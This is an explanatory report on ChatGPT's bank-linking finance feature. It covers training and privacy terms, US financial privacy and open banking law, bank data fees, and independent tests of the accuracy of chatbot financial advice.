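Conversations that use the finance feature follow the user's general ChatGPT setting for model training, with no separate switch. Users who have already turned training off need not do anything. OpenAI's policy is to use content for training unless people opt out, so a user who has never looked at the setting may be contributing conversations about their debts.

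The terms are less clear about the synced data itself. The help page's statement on training covers "conversations", which suggests that transactions ChatGPT never discusses stay out of training. However, the US privacy policy defines "Content" to include prompts, uploaded files and data from connected services, and it allows OpenAI to train models on Content.

OpenAI promises in its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), which covers a separate feature for linking medical records, not to train its foundation models on synced data or use it to target ads. Conversations about those records still follow the user's training setting. The Finances help page contains no equivalent promise. If the therapist's clinic sent a record of the session through the health feature, OpenAI could not train its foundation models on it, but the bank's record of the same session has no such explicit protection. OpenAI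 may well treat the two alike in practice, and it could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to the help page.

Deleting a conversation does not undo past training on it. Under the privacy policy, the 30-day deletion promise does not cover data that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from the account to improve its models. A user who wants to keep the therapy payment out of training should change the setting before discussing it.

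OpenAI's promises have legal force even where no privacy statute applies, because the FTC can treat a broken promise as deception. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo app that had promised to delete users' photos when they deactivated their accounts but kept them. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the photos and the models it had developed from users' images. A similar order against OpenAI would be far more disruptive, because removing one group of users' data from a large language model may require retraining it.

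Anthropic seems to offer stronger protection for Claude's finance feature. Maxam's *Anthropic adds personal finance feature to Claude* (2026) reported that Anthropic had confirmed it would not train models on conversations in the feature, but this comes from a news report, not a contract term. The general consumer terms in Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) exclude raw content from connected services from training, but not data that someone copies into a chat. Under those terms, Anthropic keeps data for 30 days if users refuse training and for five years if they allow it. According to Era, which sells a competing product, Anthropic designed Claude not to save memories from a chat in which it has used linked accounts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026) reported that Claude cannot see investment holdings, so there is also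 less data to protect.

### Is OpenAI a financial institution?

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act covers any institution whose business is a financial activity listed in the Bank Holding Company Act, even if it never holds anyone's money. The list includes lending, insurance, financial advice and the processing of financial data. The FTC's examples of covered institutions include investment advisory companies, credit counselling services and tax preparers. When it wrote its first privacy rule under the Act in 2000, the FTC also included internet companies that gather a person's accounts on one website, much as the Finances dashboard does now.

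The FTC covers only companies that are "significantly engaged" in financial activities. A shop that issues its own credit card qualifies, but a bar that lets regulars run a tab does not. The FTC considers whether the company has a formal arrangement and how often it engages in the activity. OpenAI seems closer to the shop, because it has built a dedicated product, arranged for Plaid to supply the data and opened the feature to all its US users.

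OpenAI's best counterargument comes from *American Bar Association v. FTC* (2005). The FTC tried to apply the Act to lawyers because some of them gave tax advice or handled property sales. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected this, reasoning that a law firm's business is practising law, even if some of the work is financial, and that Congress would have been clearer if it had wanted to regulate lawyers. OpenAI could similarly argue that its business is artificial intelligence.

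The comparison has limits, because the court was also concerned that the FTC was intruding on a profession that states have long regulated, and states have no such history with chatbots. A lawyer's tax advice is also usually part of legal work, while the finance feature is a separate product with its own page and data supply. A court would probably find that the Act covers the feature, but might not apply it to the rest of ChatGPT.

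Neither OpenAI's US privacy policy nor its help page mentions the Act, so users cannot tell which set of rights they have. The omission does not show that OpenAI considers itself exempt.

### Notice, sharing and reuse

A financial institution must give customers a clear privacy notice when the relationship begins. The notice must describe what data the institution collects, what kinds of companies receive it, and how it is protected. The institution must generally let people opt out before it shares their data with unaffiliated companies. The exceptions include sharing with service providers that handle the data on its behalf and sharing that the customer has requested.

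OpenAI's general privacy policy contains much of this information, but it may not be the notice that the Act requires. The FTC raised a similar problem in 2017, when it alleged that TaxSlayer, an online tax preparation service, had put its privacy policy near the end of a long licence agreement, where customers were unlikely to notice it. TaxSlayer settled the case.

The opt-out rule could limit what OpenAI shares with marketing partners. PPC Land (2026) reported that a policy update of 30 April explicitly allowed OpenAI to share user information with outside marketing partners. OpenAI describes the information as limited, says it does not sell personal data and gives users an opt-out. Besides balances and transactions, the federal privacy rule protects the fact that someone is a financial institution's customer, and data that the institution collects about them through website cookies. If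 the Act applies, OpenAI could not tell a marketing partner that someone uses the finance feature unless it had given that person the required notice and a chance to opt out.

The Act generally lets an institution use its own customers' data internally as it likes, so it does not stop OpenAI from training models on what users type about their finances.

When data comes from another institution under one of the exceptions, however, the company that receives it may use it only for the activity that the exception covers. This limit applies even if the recipient is not a financial institution, so it could bind OpenAI regardless of how a court reads the 2005 case. The user in the example directed the bank to share the therapy payment so that ChatGPT could answer questions about their money. Training a general-purpose model is hard to describe as part of that activity.

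OpenAI could reply that the training setting is part of what the user agreed to, so training on the data falls within the customer's direction. This argument is stronger if the user saw the setting when linking the account. OpenAI could also argue that the data came from the customer, who used Plaid to fetch it, and not from the bank. That argument is weaker when the bank sends the data through a connection built for Plaid. The federal open banking rule has a stricter limit on secondary use, meaning use for anything beyond the service the consumer asked for.

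Consumers cannot enforce any of these rules, because courts have consistently held that the Act does not allow private lawsuits. The FTC and the CFPB would be the main agencies enforcing them against OpenAI.

### The Safeguards Rule

In its privacy policy, OpenAI promises "commercially reasonable" security measures. The FTC's Safeguards Rule, which implements the security part of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act for most non-bank institutions, is more specific. It requires a company to:

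- put a qualified person in charge of security, who reports in writing to the board at least once a year;
- assess its risks in writing and supervise its service providers;
- encrypt customer information, both in storage and when sending it over outside networks;
- monitor its systems continuously, or run yearly penetration tests and scan for vulnerabilities every six months;
- require multi-factor authentication, which means confirming a login with something more than a password, such as a code sent to a phone.

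OpenAI may already do most of this, since large technology companies commonly encrypt data and test their systems. Its compliance with the last requirement, multi-factor authentication, is the most doubtful. At launch, OpenAI told users that they "can enable" it on their ChatGPT accounts, which makes it optional. The rule requires it for "any individual" who accesses a system containing customer information, unless the person in charge of security has approved an equally secure alternative in writing. As worded, the rule covers customers logging in.

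In late 2015, attackers used passwords stolen from other websites to get into nearly 9,000 TaxSlayer accounts, and used some of the data to file false tax returns. The FTC alleged that TaxSlayer had not adequately protected against this well-known kind of attack. An attacker who logged in to a ChatGPT user's account could read the dashboard, old conversations and saved memories, though ChatGPT cannot file a tax return or show full account numbers.

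The rule protects information about "customers", who have a continuing relationship with the institution. One of its examples is someone who receives financial advice "for a fee", so free users may not count. That matters less for linked bank data, because the rule also protects information about the customers of other financial institutions when those institutions have supplied it, and everyone who links a bank account is a customer of that bank.

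Keeping old conversations could also be a problem. A company must dispose of customer information within two years of last using it to serve the customer, unless it has a legitimate business or legal reason to keep it. OpenAI keeps conversations until the user deletes them. It could argue that a searchable history is part of the service, but that argument is less persuasive if the user stopped using ChatGPT three years earlier.

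Since May 2024, the rule has also required companies to report a breach to the FTC within 30 days of discovering it if someone acquired the unencrypted information of at least 500 consumers without their authorization. The FTC intends to publish these reports, but the rule doesn't require companies to notify the people affected. If OpenAI became an SEC-registered adviser, the SEC's privacy rule, Regulation S-P, would apply instead. The SEC amended it in 2024 to require firms to notify affected customers.

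### When state law gives way to federal law

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents the right to see, correct and delete their personal information, and to stop companies from selling it. It exempts information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, but not the whole company that handles it. If the federal Act covers the finance feature, Californians lose these state rights over their synced bank data but keep them over their other ChatGPT data. Otherwise, they have these rights over both. OpenAI offers its deletion tools either way, but state regulators could enforce a right to delete the bank data only if the federal Act doesn't cover it.

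A separate state law, the California Financial Information Privacy Act, protects financial data more strictly than the federal Act. It generally requires an institution to get a customer's written permission before sharing their data with unaffiliated companies, whereas the federal Act only gives the customer a chance to object.

Californians can also sue over some data breaches even when the federal Act applies. They can claim between $107 and $799 per person per incident without proving a loss, so claims by a million users would total at least $107 million. But the right covers only certain kinds of unencrypted data, such as a name together with an account number and its access code. A theft of only balances and grocery purchases would probably not qualify, because ChatGPT never receives full account numbers. The covered data also includes medical information, so the therapy payment might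 count.

Some states, including Virginia and Texas, exempt any company covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act from their general privacy laws. Read literally, this exemption would cover all of ChatGPT because of a single finance feature, including conversations about health or religion. A court might avoid that result by deciding that OpenAI as a whole is not a financial institution. Connecticut and Montana recently replaced similar broad exemptions with narrower ones.

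The same gap affects health information. OpenAI acknowledges in its health notice that some of the data it handles may fall under Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which consumers can enforce in court. That law defines health data broadly enough that a weekly payment to a psychotherapist could qualify. However, it exempts information that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act governs, so this user could have less protection if the federal Act applies than if it doesn't.

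The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 protects the bank's copy of the payment but not OpenAI's. Under the act, a federal agency that wants someone's bank records must usually notify the customer first and give them a chance to object. The act covers banks, card issuers, credit unions and consumer finance companies, and OpenAI is none of these. Other federal law may require a warrant for the contents of a chat, but courts have not settled how it applies to chatbots. OpenAI's policy allows it to give data to government authorities when the law requires it, and in some other cases, such as to prevent fraud.

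### What two earlier cases showed

Plaid has paid to settle a privacy lawsuit over how it connects bank accounts. Users of apps such as Venmo alleged in a federal class action in northern California that Plaid had shown them login screens resembling their banks' own. They said they had entered their passwords without realizing they were giving them to Plaid, and that Plaid then collected more data than the apps needed. The judge dismissed several claims in 2021 but allowed others, including invasion of privacy, to continue.

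Plaid denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay $58 million, which the court approved in July 2022. That was about 59 cents for each of the estimated 98 million class members before legal fees, although only those who filed claims received money. The changes to Plaid's practices probably mattered more. It agreed to delete some of the data it had collected, limit what it stored, explain its role more clearly and maintain a website, Plaid Portal, where people can see and end their connections. OpenAI's help page now refers users to it. The settlement did not decide whether Plaid had broken the law, but the claims that survived suggest that a user's click does not count as consent to data collection they didn't know about.

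The other case showed that a court can override OpenAI's deletion promises. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argued that deleted chats might contain evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and its wording included temporary chats. OpenAI objected that it would have to break its privacy commitments to users not involved in the lawsuit, but a district judge upheld the order in June.

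The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after the two sides agreed to lift it, and Judge Wang approved the agreement in October. OpenAI then returned to deleting chats within 30 days. But it had to retain what it had already saved under the order and keep preserving data from accounts the publishers had identified. In a separate dispute over evidence, the court ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

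None of these chats used linked accounts, because the finance feature did not exist until May 2026. A similar order today could cover conversations that include a user's salary, debts and payments to a therapist. Users can be certain of keeping this information out of such an order only by not having those conversations. Removing names and account details might not hide a user's identity, since a few dated purchases can identify someone.

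### What a conversation adds to a bank statement

A budgeting app would also record the $140 payment, but usually not why the user was in therapy. ChatGPT can ask a follow-up question, and a user who wants better advice has a reason to answer in detail. They might mention a separation, a gambling problem or a plan to leave their job. ChatGPT can then save some of this as financial memories for later conversations. This is the main reason to consider the finance feature a greater privacy risk than older apps that receive the same data from Plaid.

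Transactions are revealing even without the conversation. Ridhi Shetty of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned in The Record's *Experts warn of privacy risks* that financial data can expose a person's habits, vulnerabilities and relationships.

OpenAI says the feature is read-only and optional, since people can use ChatGPT without linking any accounts. Read-only access means that neither a ChatGPT error nor someone with a stolen ChatGPT password can directly move money out of the bank. But Diana Kelley, the chief information security officer at Noma Security, told The Record that "view-only does not mean low-risk", because someone who took over an account could see the user's debts, investments and goals together. She advised users to turn on multi-factor authentication, disable training for sensitive chats, and delete chats and memories they no longer need.

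The feature is also optional only for the person who links the account. In NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT Is Ready to Connect to Your Bank Accounts*, Rosanna Bellini, an assistant professor, warned that linking joint and custodial accounts can expose a spouse's or child's finances without their consent. In the example, ChatGPT receives the spouse's purchases from the shared account along with the payment to the therapist. The spouse could use the federal opt-out to limit the bank's own data sharing, but not sharing that a customer has requested. Unless the bank offers a way to block the connection, the spouse would have to ask the user to disconnect the account or move their spending elsewhere.

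## What do the open banking rules allow OpenAI and Plaid to do?

No federal agency currently enforces limits on bank data under the open banking rule. The CFPB adopted the rule in October 2024 under section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, and a year later a court barred the agency from enforcing it. OpenAI and Plaid instead rely mainly on the user's consent and private contracts. If enforced, the 2024 rule would be much stricter and would probably stop OpenAI from training general-purpose models on bank data by default or using that data to choose ads. The CFPB is now rewriting the rule, but much of it may survive.

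### What the 2024 rule requires

Under Section 1033, the CFPB writes the rules for consumers' right to their financial data. The Dodd-Frank Act defines "consumer" to include "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual". The CFPB relied on that definition to extend the right to apps that a consumer authorizes.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025), the rule applies to banks and credit unions with at least $850 million in assets, and to certain other companies. They must supply 24 months of transactions, the account's terms and basic account information. They may not charge the consumer or the app for this data.

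The rule does not cover every account that ChatGPT can link. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026) explains that the CFPB started with credit cards and Regulation E accounts because most consumer spending passes through them. Regulation E is the federal rule on electronic transfers, and the accounts under it are mainly checking, savings and prepaid accounts. The open banking rule leaves out mortgages, car loans and most investments. A broker would usually have no duty under it to send ChatGPT a list of someone's shares, and its limits on using data would not protect that list.

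For the finance feature, OpenAI would be the "authorized third party" and Plaid its data aggregator. To become an authorized third party, a company must tell the consumer what data it wants and why, promise to follow the rule's limits, and get the consumer's express consent. Plaid could handle these steps for OpenAI, but OpenAI would remain responsible for them. Plaid would also have to accept the same limits on the data.

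The main limit is that a company may collect, use and keep only the data "reasonably necessary" to provide the product or service the consumer requested. It may collect data for at most a year before asking for permission again. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB releases final rule on financial data sharing* (2024) noted that the company must delete the data if the consumer withdraws permission. However, it may keep data it still needs for the requested service.

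The rule is strictest about targeted advertising, cross-selling other products, and selling the data, none of which it treats as part of another service. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Reopens Its Open Banking Rule for Comment*, a law firm summary, says a company needs separate express consent for them. A budgeting app could not get that consent by adding a line about ads to the form for its budgeting service.

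### Would the finance feature pass?

OpenAI would have to change several practices to comply with the 2024 rule. The table shows how the rule would apply to covered accounts, such as a checking account at a large bank.

| Practice | Likely result | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from linked accounts | Pass | Nothing needed |
| Training general-purpose models on chats that contain bank data, unless the user opts out | Fail | Leave these chats out of training, or get separate consent |
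| Choosing ads from bank data | Fail, if OpenAI does this | Keep bank data out of ad selection, or get separate consent |
| Keeping financial memories while the account is linked | Mostly pass | Keep only what later answers need |
| Keeping bank data in chats and memories after the user disconnects | Doubtful | Remove the bank data |
| Syncing for more than a year on one authorization | Fail | Ask again every year |

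Whether OpenAI could train on the data depends on which product the user requested. The rule allows a company to use data to improve that product, so OpenAI could use people's corrections to make ChatGPT better at recognizing transfers between accounts. But training a general-purpose model also improves the model's help with code and essays, which the user did not request by linking a bank account.

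OpenAI might argue that the requested product is ChatGPT as a whole. It would still have to show that training is reasonably necessary to provide ChatGPT. The finance feature keeps working for people who turn training off, which suggests that training isn't reasonably necessary.

The rule covers data that comes from the bank, so it doesn't apply when a user types that they owe $6,000 on a credit card. If ChatGPT reads that balance from the linked account and repeats it, the figure is probably still covered. Both kinds of data can appear in one conversation, so OpenAI would find it simpler to leave the whole conversation out of training than to separate them.

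OpenAI has not ruled out using bank data to choose ads. If it showed an ad for a balance-transfer card because of the $6,000 balance, that would be targeted advertising, and OpenAI could not justify it by saying that ads pay for the Free plan. It could still show ads chosen without the bank data.

ChatGPT can use a user's balances to recommend a card when they ask which one to get, because they have requested that help. Promoting a partner's tax software to a user who asked only about their dining bill would look more like cross-selling.

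Most financial memories would be outside the rule because they come from the user, not the bank. A memory based on a bank record, such as a weekly payment to a therapist, is probably covered. OpenAI has a good reason to keep it while the account is linked, since ChatGPT uses it in later answers. Chats and memories remain after the user disconnects the account. OpenAI could defend keeping the old chats as a history the user wants, but it would have much less reason to keep using the bank data in them.

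Yearly authorization would be the easiest requirement to meet. Someone who linked a checking account on launch day, 15 May 2026, would have to renew by 15 May 2027. If they ignored the request, syncing would have to stop. Some people would miss the request and lose an up-to-date dashboard, but it would remind others of a connection they had forgotten.

### The lawsuit and the CFPB's changes of position

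The CFPB finalized the rule on 22 October 2024, after a process that began in 2016. That day Forcht Bank, a Kentucky community bank, sued to block it, together with the Kentucky Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group. The rule took effect on 17 January 2025, but the largest banks had until 1 April 2026 to comply and the smallest covered banks until 2030.

After the change of administration, the CFPB stopped defending its rule. On 30 May 2025, it asked the court to cancel the rule, a move that Poindexter and Quamme (2025) called a "rare step" in *Open Banking Is On Ice*. The Financial Technology Association, which represents fintech companies, took over the defence.

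Two months later the CFPB changed position again and asked for time to rewrite the rule. Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Likely to Take Quicker Route in Revising Open Banking Rule* (2025) attributed the reversal to cryptocurrency backers, including Donald Trump Jr. and the White House adviser David Sacks. They had objected to JPMorgan's plan to charge for data, which the 2024 rule would have prohibited.

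The CFPB reopened the rule on 22 August 2025 with a notice titled *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025). The agency asked 36 questions about who may act for a consumer, whether banks may charge fees, and how to protect the data, and it received 13,981 comments. But it had not postponed the compliance deadlines, so the banks asked the court to step in. By then, the court had moved the first deadline to 30 June 2026.

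Judge Danny Reeves did so on 29 October 2025. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Judge delays effective dates of CFPB's open banking rule* (2025) quotes him as finding it "unlikely that the CFPB will issue a new Rule" before the first deadline. He did not want banks to spend millions on complying with a rule that the CFPB itself considered unlawful. ABA Banking Journal's *Kentucky federal court enjoins CFPB from enforcing current 1033 final rule* (2025) summarizes his four reasons for thinking that the banks would probably win:

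- Section 1033 covers sharing with consumers and with agents who resemble fiduciaries, not with commercial third parties.
- The CFPB did not consider how its requirements would combine to increase security risks. It required banks to share sensitive data while giving them few grounds to refuse.
- Congress did not clearly authorize a ban on fees.
- The deadlines relied on industry standards that did not yet exist.

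The first reason matters most for OpenAI, a commercial company that disclaims any fiduciary duty. Under Reeves's reading of section 1033, OpenAI has no right to a customer's data, and each bank can decide whether to share it. But this was a preliminary ruling on what the banks were likely to prove. An appeal to the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky, is on hold while the CFPB revises the rule.

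The CFPB expected to run out of money in early 2026, and in late 2025 it considered issuing a replacement open banking rule without waiting for public comment. Goodwin's *Fintech* (2026), a law firm outlook, noted that the CFPB had told a court to expect this "interim final" rule in 2026. The CFPB then obtained more funding. Cooley's *Reports Suggest CFPB Plans Full Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking for Open Banking Rewrite* described reports that the agency planned to return to the normal process, which is slower but gives opponents fewer procedural grounds to sue.

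The original deadline of 1 April 2026 passed without enforcement. In June, Consumer Finance Monitor reported that the CFPB intended to let banks charge fees after answering a certain number of requests for free. By 6 August, the CFPB had sent its proposal to the White House for review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026), but the text was not yet public.

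Such reviews normally take up to 90 days, and a public comment period follows. Berry (2026) reports in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* that experts predicted either banks or fintech companies would sue, depending on the fees.

### What is in force in December 2026

Section 1033 remains law, and the 2024 rule is still in the Code of Federal Regulations. *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026), a note by the law firm Cozen O'Connor, describes the rule as existing "on paper, but not in practice".

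| Source of rules | Status | Effect on OpenAI and Plaid |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1033 | In force | Gives consumers a right to their data, though it is disputed whether commercial apps can use that right |
| The 2024 rule | On the books, but the CFPB may not enforce it | No federal enforcement; states might try |
| The CFPB's rewrite | Sent for White House review in August 2026 | None until the CFPB issues a final rule |
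| Contracts among banks, Plaid and apps | In force | Bind the companies that signed them |

OpenAI is also bound by its promises to users and probably by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, but neither sets a one-year limit on access.

States might try to enforce the 2024 rule. Consumer Finance Monitor pointed out that the injunction binds only the CFPB, so state attorneys general and regulators could argue that they still have their own powers under the Dodd-Frank Act. But a company takes on the rule's limits by promising to follow them when it seeks data as an authorized third party. If OpenAI gets its data through Plaid's contracts and never made that promise, a state would have trouble showing that the limits apply to OpenAI.

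Contracts therefore govern much of what the CFPB meant the rule to govern. Agreements between banks and data aggregators typically cover security, audits, liability, service levels and fees. A bank can also use them to restrict what apps do with the data. But users are not parties to these contracts and often cannot read them, so they would usually struggle to enforce a limit on model training a bank had negotiated.

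A contract can also determine how Plaid connects to a bank. American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* (2026) reported that Truist agreed in March 2026 to move its customers' Plaid connections to a dedicated data interface. Customers then don't have to give Plaid their bank passwords. In the older method, screen scraping, an aggregator logs in as the customer and copies the data it finds. In October 2025, Wells Fargo told another aggregator, Trustly, to stop scraping its customers' data, but Trustly continued.

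New York could restore much of the federal rule through state law. Two matching bills, introduced in March 2026, would ban fees and limit apps to data they reasonably need. They would also cover all consumer financial products, which the CFPB's rule did not, and set penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Both bills were still in committee in late June. If they passed, banks could argue that federal banking law overrides the ban on fees.

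A bill in Congress, the GUARD Financial Data Act, would amend the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act to add a similar limit on collecting and disclosing data. It would also require more notice about AI use and override state privacy laws for the institutions it covers.

### JPMorgan's price for data

In July 2025 JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, told data aggregators that it would begin charging for customer data. Three senators, citing Forbes, wrote in a letter that the proposed charge to Plaid was an estimated $300 million a year, more than 75% of Plaid's 2024 revenue (Senate Banking Committee, 2025).

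Plaid probably pays JPMorgan less than $300 million, which was the bank's reported opening demand. In September 2025 the two companies announced an agreement that "includes a pricing structure", but they didn't publish the prices. They said the agreement would not affect Plaid's existing customer contracts or what those customers paid. The finance feature launched eight months later, so that assurance is weak evidence about OpenAI's costs.

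Other aggregators soon faced the same fees. Payments Dive reported in November 2025 that Yodlee had reached an updated agreement with JPMorgan over access fees. By April 2026, JPMorgan had agreements covering all the aggregator traffic on its data interfaces. According to BIIA's *Industry fears fees will hand advantage to incumbents over challengers*, the head of PNC, another large bank, said he was considering fees too.

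### Why fees matter to a free chatbot

Banks charge the aggregator, which can pass the cost on to apps. Users on the Free plan pay OpenAI no subscription fee, but their accounts still sync automatically. If banks charge for each request, the cost depends largely on how often accounts sync.

Suppose a bank charged a tenth of a cent per request and 50 million free users each linked three accounts. This price is invented because the real ones are secret. Syncing every account daily would take 1,095 requests per user per year and cost about $55 million in total. If ChatGPT fetched new data only when a user asked about money, say twice a month, the annual cost would fall to $3.6 million.

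The CFPB's idea of charging only after a number of free requests could have the same effect. An app that refreshed accounts occasionally might never pay, while one that kept a dashboard up to date might pay for most of its requests. OpenAI could respond by syncing free users' accounts less often, limiting how many they can link, or moving the feature back to paid plans. It could also try to earn more from ads, but a rule like the 2024 one would stop it from targeting them with the bank data.

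JPMorgan reportedly set its highest prices for companies focused on payments. ChatGPT cannot move money from linked accounts, so the data it uses might cost less than the data a payment app uses. OpenAI could also absorb a fee more easily than a start-up whose only product is a budgeting app. Fees might therefore protect banks from ChatGPT less than they help ChatGPT against smaller competitors.

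PYMNTS's *Financial Data Aggregators Get Pulled Into the AI Finance Race* says AI companies may eventually connect to banks directly. OpenAI could then negotiate its own prices, although replacing Plaid's bank connections would take a long time.

### The banks' case

Banks argue that they pay to build and secure the systems for sharing data, while other companies profit from them. JPMorgan also complained about the number of data requests. Many came from a permission the customer had given once, when opening an account with an app, rather than from a new request by the customer. A JPMorgan spokesperson said charges would "incentivise more responsible data access behaviours".

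This argument applies fairly well to a chatbot that refreshes accounts its users rarely ask about. But charging for requests would do little to protect privacy, because ChatGPT might fetch a month's transactions in one request instead of thirty, and OpenAI would still hold them all.

Banks' concerns about security are more persuasive. The American Bankers Association wants regulators to supervise data aggregators and large fintech companies continuously, and wants banks to remain free to check who receives the data. It also wants an end to screen scraping, as ABA Banking Journal reported. None of these measures depends on fees, and supervision would address the risk of a breach at OpenAI or Plaid much more directly than fees would.

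The 2024 rule also left the existing liability rules in place. Under Regulation E, banks generally have to reimburse customers for unauthorized transfers. A thief who broke into someone's ChatGPT account would learn enough about their recent purchases to impersonate their bank. If the thief then tricked the user into revealing their bank password and emptied their bank account, the bank might have to cover the loss even though the purchase information had leaked from ChatGPT. The American Bankers Association therefore wants the companies responsible for a breach to report it and compensate those affected.

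### The case for free access

Fintech trade groups reply that banks need most of these systems anyway. In a joint letter, they called the costs "routine business expenses, not new burdens created by open banking rules". Consumer Reports also urged the CFPB to keep access free and strengthen privacy and security, according to Particle.news' *CFPB Weighs Fees as Final Comments Land on Open Banking Rule*.

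Senators Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the CFPB on 19 November 2025, asking it to reinstate the 2024 rule. They argued that a right to one's own data means little without help from an app, because few people could use years of bank records they downloaded themselves. If banks can make that help too expensive, they can make the right useless without refusing any customer's request.

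The senators also argued that fees would violate section 1033, but this argument is weaker because the section does not mention fees. The American Bankers Association concludes from the same omission that fees are allowed, and Reeves sided with the banks. The senators' economic argument is stronger. They cited the CFPB's earlier finding that each bank is the only supplier of its own customers' data. A Chase customer cannot get their Chase transactions from a cheaper bank, so competition does little to keep the price down. Letting banks recover only their costs, as the CFPB was reportedly planning in late 2025, would partly address this objection.

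There is more agreement about access to data itself. FedScoop's *Senate Democrats urge CFPB to ignore big banks' interest* reported that two senior House Republicans, French Hill and Bill Huizenga, also urged the CFPB to let consumers share their data with "authorized firms".

Banks had wanted to limit access to fiduciaries, but the senators opposed this too. They thought the limit would shut out legitimate fintech companies and that the 2024 rule's safeguards were enough. Bloomberg Government's sources did not expect the CFPB to include the requirement. If it did, OpenAI would have to either accept a duty to act in its users' best interest, which it now disclaims, or depend on each bank's willingness to share the data.

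## How good is the advice, and how far do people rely on it?

ChatGPT's broad guidance on saving and investing mostly agrees with standard economics. But it makes mistakes about specific rules and products, and the portfolio it recommends can depend heavily on the user's answer to one question about risk. None of the independent tests described here used linked accounts, so they show little about how well ChatGPT reads a user's own transactions. In surveys, only a minority of people say they trust chatbots on money, but participants in experiments readily follow chatbots' advice.

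The quality of the advice matters under several of the laws above. If OpenAI is an investment adviser, it must reasonably believe that ChatGPT's advice is in the client's best interest, and it could hardly believe this about a type of answer its own tests had shown to be wrong. The ban on deception covers OpenAI's claims about quality, including any score it publishes. An unfairness case requires substantial injury, which depends on how often ChatGPT makes mistakes and how many people act on them. A regulator with few staff would want to know the same two things before opening an investigation.

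### OpenAI's benchmark

OpenAI developed an internal benchmark of difficult personal finance tasks, using criteria from the finance professionals who evaluated the feature. The score is a weighted combination of accuracy and expert-graded response quality. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the feature's default model at launch, scored 79 out of 100. GPT-5.5 Pro, available on the most expensive plan, scored 82.5.

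A score of 79 reflects both quality and accuracy, so it does not mean that 79% of the answers were right. OpenAI has not published the tasks, and its announcement does not give the weights. If the two counted equally, a model with 95 for accuracy and 63 for quality would score 79, and so would a model with 63 for accuracy and 95 for quality. The second model would be much more dangerous, because it would explain wrong answers well. The announcement also gives no score for human planners, so readers cannot tell whether a professional would score lower or higher on the same tasks.

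A benchmark of the model may also miss errors that arise elsewhere in the product. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), a paper on AI systems in banks, argues that validation should cover the whole deployed system. For the finance feature, that would include the data from Plaid, the financial memories, and the software that categorizes transactions. That software can miscount spending even when the model reasons well.

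SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Thinking also scored 60% on FinanceAgent, a separate benchmark that covers tasks such as analyzing company earnings reports. Few people need to do this for a household budget.

OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's models since it published the May scores. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), in August it updated GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro users to make it more reliable with facts, and made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for free users. Free users gained access to the finance feature in October. If the feature uses the same defaults, they have never used it with either of the models that OpenAI scored in May.

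### Who has tested chatbots independently

The British consumer group Which? has twice tested chatbots on everyday questions. Three academic studies looked at advice on saving and investing. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) examined which facts about a client determine the recommended portfolio. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) simulated what would happen to people who followed a chatbot's advice for life. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the advice changes when a client gives a different answer to a question about risk. The models it tested included GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which are newer than those in OpenAI's August update.

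| Test | Models | Questions or clients | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which?, November 2025 | Six AI tools | 40 questions on money, law, health, consumer rights and travel | Experts graded accuracy, clarity, usefulness, relevance and ethical responsibility | ChatGPT 64%; range 55% to 71% |
| Which?, 2026 | Free versions of five AI tools | 15 personal finance questions | Researchers gave up to 20 points on each of five criteria | ChatGPT 60%; best score 68% |
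| Ross and Lo, April 2026 | GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4 | 1,000 invented clients | Statistical analysis of what predicted each portfolio | Risk tolerance dominated in most models |
| Choukhmane and colleagues, July 2026 | GPT-5.2, with checks on GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3 Flash | Prompts from 952 US adults | Simulation of whole lifetimes | Advice mostly closer to economic theory than people's actual behaviour |
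| Bakshi and colleagues, October 2026 | Seven, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 800 real US households | Changed only the answer about risk | Recommended stock share moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average |

### Wrong facts and figures

ChatGPT did poorly in both consumer tests. In 2025 it came second from bottom, according to TechRound. In 2026 it tied for last place with Perplexity, and both scored 58% on accuracy. Google's Gemini scored highest on accuracy, at 67%.

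One question in the 2025 test was how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an Isa, a British tax-free savings account. The figure was deliberately wrong, as the limit is £20,000. Which? reported that Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it, while ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot gave advice on investing the full £25,000. Someone who followed that advice could have paid in £5,000 too much and broken the tax rules. An American who misremembers the annual limit on retirement contributions could run into the same problem.

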